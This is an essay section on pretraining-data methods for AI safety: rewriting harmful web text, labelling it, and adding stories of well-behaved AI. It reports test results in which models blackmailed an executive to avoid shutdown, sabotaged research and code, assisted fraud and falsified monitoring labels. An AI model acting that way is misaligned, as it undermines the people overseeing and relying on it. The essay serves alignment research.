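A developer who can't remove deception and cruelty from a corpus without ruining it can keep them and change what a model learns from them. The developer can rewrite a harmful passage so that it explains the harm, or keep the original wording and label it, which makes it possible to ask the model later for text that isn't harmful. The developer can also leave the existing text unchanged and add new text that shows better conduct.

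### Rewriting the web for children

*Safety Pretraining* describes the most thorough attempt at rewriting. The researchers first had GPT-4o mini score a sample of web pages from 0 to 5. A page with nothing unsafe scores 0, a brief mention of a crime scores 3, and a violent threat scores 5. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the rest, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores to miss as few unsafe pages as possible.

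Choosing the classifiers required care because small language models tended to rate harmless text as harmful. One gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4, partly for "potential radiation exposure", referring to sunlight. Another gave some Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for illegal activity.

Next, a model with 8 billion parameters rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. It was instructed to use formats such as a teacher's script, a podcast or a talk between a parent and child, mostly for an audience of about middle-school age. It also had to keep the facts, explain why anything sensitive was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. This produced about 100 billion tokens of new text.

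One original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the page, two of the three Black victims are still hanging in the picture, and postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that racism led some people to do "very hurtful things". The published part of their conversation leaves out Duluth, the date and the souvenirs. The souvenirs were the page's best evidence of cruelty, because they suggest that people enjoyed the killings.

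Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person asks for help with, for example, a fraud, and the other politely refuses and explains why. A model then turned these dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson.

Finally, the researchers inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe text so that the model would associate the marker with such text. When the finished model writes, a search program compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half that, based on the model's predictions, are most likely to lead to the marker.

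### Rewriting compared with filtering

The researchers tested all this on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary safety training, every version refused nearly all harmful requests. They then briefly trained the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to weaken safety training, and tested them again. In this table, each row from the third on adds something to the row above it.

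| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus markers and the search program | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything. *Safety Pretraining* suggests that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. By the paper's figures, the refusals account for 8.5 percentage points and the moral lessons for 5.1, although the paper says the moral lessons brought the largest gain. The refusals are close to what the test measures, so their effect is less surprising than that of the rewritten pages.

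A follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models on safe pages first and added the rewritten text and refusals later. Models trained on safe pages throughout were again the least safe before any post-training. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were those given the rewritten text and refusals after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first.

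The evidence is less clear on whether rewriting preserves facts better than filtering. On a trivia test, Sam and colleagues' model scored 12.7% when given rewritten text from the start and 6.0% when trained only on safe pages. But in *Safety Pretraining*, the model trained only on safe pages scored 34.6% on a test of the same name, slightly above the 33.0% for the model that also had rewritten pages. The two papers used models of the same size and similar data, so the gap between their scores is hard to explain.

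### What a rewrite of Harlan would lose

Suppose that the woman Harlan is robbing, Nora, does not recognise the letter he has just put in the fire. The invented scene goes on:

> "Did he write any of this down?" Nora asked. "You know what he thought of lawyers," Harlan said. She laughed, because she did know, and gave him the key to the cash box.

A rewrite in the style of a teacher's script might read:

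> In this story, a man called Harlan stole from Nora by pretending to help her. He lied about what her brother wanted, and she trusted him and gave him her key. Lying to take someone's money is wrong. If anybody offers to look after your money, it's a good idea to talk to a person you trust first.

The rewrite keeps the plot and gives sensible advice. It also puts the moral judgment before the lie, where a model that predicts from left to right can use it.

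The main loss is Harlan's answer. When Nora asks for evidence, he replies with something true about her brother that makes the question seem silly. A swindler can no longer learn that move from the rewritten text, and someone in Nora's position can no longer learn to notice that he hasn't answered her. Adults also wouldn't choose to read the rewrite as fiction, so a model trained on villains only in this form would probably write poor novels.

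A gentler rewrite could keep the dialogue and add a sentence saying that Harlan has avoided the question. That would help Nora more, but it would also explain the trick to the swindler.

The instructions in *Safety Pretraining* are poorly suited to this kind of harm. The scoring scale covers swearing, slurs, violence and crime but not polite lies, so the scene might score 0 unless the classifier detected the theft. Harlan's sentences also already satisfy the rule that every sentence must be safe on its own. If the letter burned in the next chapter, a model given only this passage would have no evidence that anything needed rewriting.

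Historical documents lose their value as evidence, since a rewritten version of von Trotha's order would no longer be the order.

### Labelling text as good or bad

Labelling avoids these losses because the original words stay in the corpus. An early test of it comes from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, who called the method conditional training. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity. The researchers then put one marker before sentences that scored well and a different one before the rest, and trained a model on all of it. With c_i for the marker before sentence x_i, the loss is

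L = −Σ log p(c_i, x_i | earlier markers and sentences)

The model therefore learns what tends to follow each marker. To get harmless text, the developer starts the model off with the good marker.

The models were tiny even for 2023, with 124 million parameters. The average toxicity score of their output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with markers, and the models trained with markers did about as well as ordinary ones on a reading comprehension test. Filtering out whole documents also reduced toxicity, but in two other experiments, on personal information and code style, filtering made models noticeably worse at general prediction.

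Korbak and colleagues also had another model write prompts to draw out offensive replies and refine them over ten rounds. The models trained with markers resisted these prompts much better than ordinary ones. But they had still learned what offensive text looks like and could produce it, and their replies kept getting worse through the last round.

They found that markers worked better when used throughout pretraining than when used only in the last part of it, and later results support this. In *Safety Pretraining*, models trained with the marker only after pretraining complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for models trained with it from the start. Sam and colleagues found that early markers also made it easier to distinguish harmful from harmless text using a model's internal activity, which should help with the kind of steering Li and colleagues tried.

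Classifier mistakes do less damage when passages are labeled instead of cut. If the illustrative passage filter applied labels, the 490 million harmless passages it wrongly cut would be mislabeled, but the model would still train on them. Missed passages are a more serious problem. If the classifier overlooks Harlan's lie, the lie is marked as good text, and the model trains on it as such. Nobody has yet published a test of labels for deception, which classifiers would miss far more often than insults.

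### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Work on the third approach has mostly dealt with a narrower subject, how texts portray AI systems. If most stories about AI end in betrayal, a model trained on them and told to act as an AI assistant may predict that the assistant will betray someone.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, the researchers used a list of keywords to filter out general discussion of AI and unflattering mentions of other intelligent machines, including Hal, the ship's computer from the story that Grosse and colleagues traced. They removed about 9% of the pretraining text this way and replaced it with more of the remaining text. Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training text and showed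 AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of them. The researchers held back the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

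| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The held-back questions show that the model hadn't just memorised answers. But they were also two-choice questions about AI safety, and the same language model wrote both sets, so they are a fairly weak test of whether the effect carries over to new situations.

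A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the unfiltered model's score of 45% is weak evidence that it had learned a preference for betrayal. It may often have had no strong preference either way. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain by guessing.

Most of the difference remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model given extra stories of bad AI also ended up better than the unfiltered one, which resembles the result of the 4chan experiment. Training on the good examples lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment.

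A developer can use this method without restarting pretraining. Adding about 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining reduced the rate of bad choices after post-training to 15.2%. Spreading about ten times as many examples throughout training reduced it to 13.2%.

The researchers recommend against filtering out discussion of AI, because the filter added little once the model had good examples. In many of the added documents, an AI considers a bad option, sees why it is tempting and rejects it, whereas filtered text gives a model few examples of such choices. They also expect that a model without knowledge of how AI can go wrong would be less useful for safety research and for advising policymakers. Like Rathi and Radford, they think filtering may still be necessary for details of how developers monitor models.

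### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail tests

Anthropic has since applied a similar idea to its own products. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the scenario, in which an AI that monitors a company's email discovers that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of cases.

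In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a longer technical account and blame a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the test the model acted on its own with access to email. They think the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They write that it "most likely learned" this expectation from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes a stronger public statement, in which Anthropic attributes the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

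The experiments support parts of this account:

- In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.
- A smaller model went through a shortened version of Anthropic's post-training, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off.
- Training on 14 million tokens of new stories, in which an AI acts well, reduced misbehaviour even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

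These results suggest that the behaviour came from pretraining and that stories can change it. They do not show that science fiction caused it, because nobody retrained the model without science fiction. New stories might correct the behaviour even if the model learned it from thrillers about human blackmailers or from office emails.

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to testing the cause because it removed text and retrained. But its filter removed news and research about AI along with the fiction, and it measured choices between two written options rather than blackmail. The model trained on the filtered data still chose the bad option 31% of the time.

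### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues' most useful finding is that examples of good behaviour worked much better when they included the AI's reasons. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 records in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the records also explained its values and why it was refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

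An even less direct kind of training also worked. In the "difficult advice" data, the person faces the dilemma, and the assistant helps them think it through in line with Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant resisted temptation. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude revised each answer against the constitution, misbehaviour was 19%.

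Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and they narrated the AI's thinking and its reasons for acting. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. They are unsure whether the narrated reasoning mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have had the same effect.

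If narrated reasons do teach a model how to behave, a villain's reasons might too. Iago, for example, explains his to the audience at length. None of these experiments tested whether a model learns more from a villain who explains his reasons than from one who simply acts.

### Stories about AI and stories about people

It is easy to see why a model acting as an AI assistant would draw on stories about AI assistants, such as Hal. But Harlan is a man in a novel, and nothing in a chatbot's prompt suggests that it should behave like him. Evidence that stories about Hal affect an assistant is therefore not evidence that stories about Harlan do.

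Few documents show an AI making a hard decision well, so adding 1% more text with such stories can change the overall picture a model gets. But human writing already includes many honest people as well as liars, so adding 1% more text about honest characters might make little difference.

This difference could help developers. If an assistant behaves as it expects AI assistants to behave, a developer can keep *Othello* in the training data and change that expectation instead. The model would still learn how Iago manipulates people but wouldn't treat him as an example of how an AI assistant behaves. The result with Claude's name fits this idea, since the model behaved better when the AI in the scenario had the name used in its safety training.

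However, OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment suggests that the separation isn't complete. The feature that made GPT-4o misbehave responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, not just machines. An assistant that expects AIs to behave well might therefore still act like a human villain after bad training. The failure of *Alignment Pretraining* to prevent emergent misalignment is at least consistent with this.

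*Safety Pretraining* rewrote text about people harming each other, including fraud and racist violence. But it tested whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it lies to its users.

### Narrow tests and remaining knowledge

The blackmail scenario was never meant to be representative. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to have something to show policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".

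Anthropic's results show that a narrow test can mislead. After training on situations similar to the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues therefore prefer training data that doesn't resemble the test. They also check models with a broader automated assessment, though they accept that it too covers a limited number of situations. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented new cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

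A model might also learn what good behaviour sounds like without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues reply that models that knew the constitution better also behaved better in the blackmail test, so they were not only reciting it. But the researchers also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and even Claude Opus 4.5 still did.

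Every method in this section leaves the model with the knowledge that a filter would try to remove. *Safety Pretraining* counts this as an advantage. But it is a drawback for knowledge such as how to make a virus more dangerous, because a user who gets past the model's good habits can still obtain it. *Alignment Pretraining* therefore suggests combining methods: adding good examples, putting existing accounts of bad AI behaviour in context, and filtering only selected material.

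Changing how the text is presented also doesn't change what later training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.
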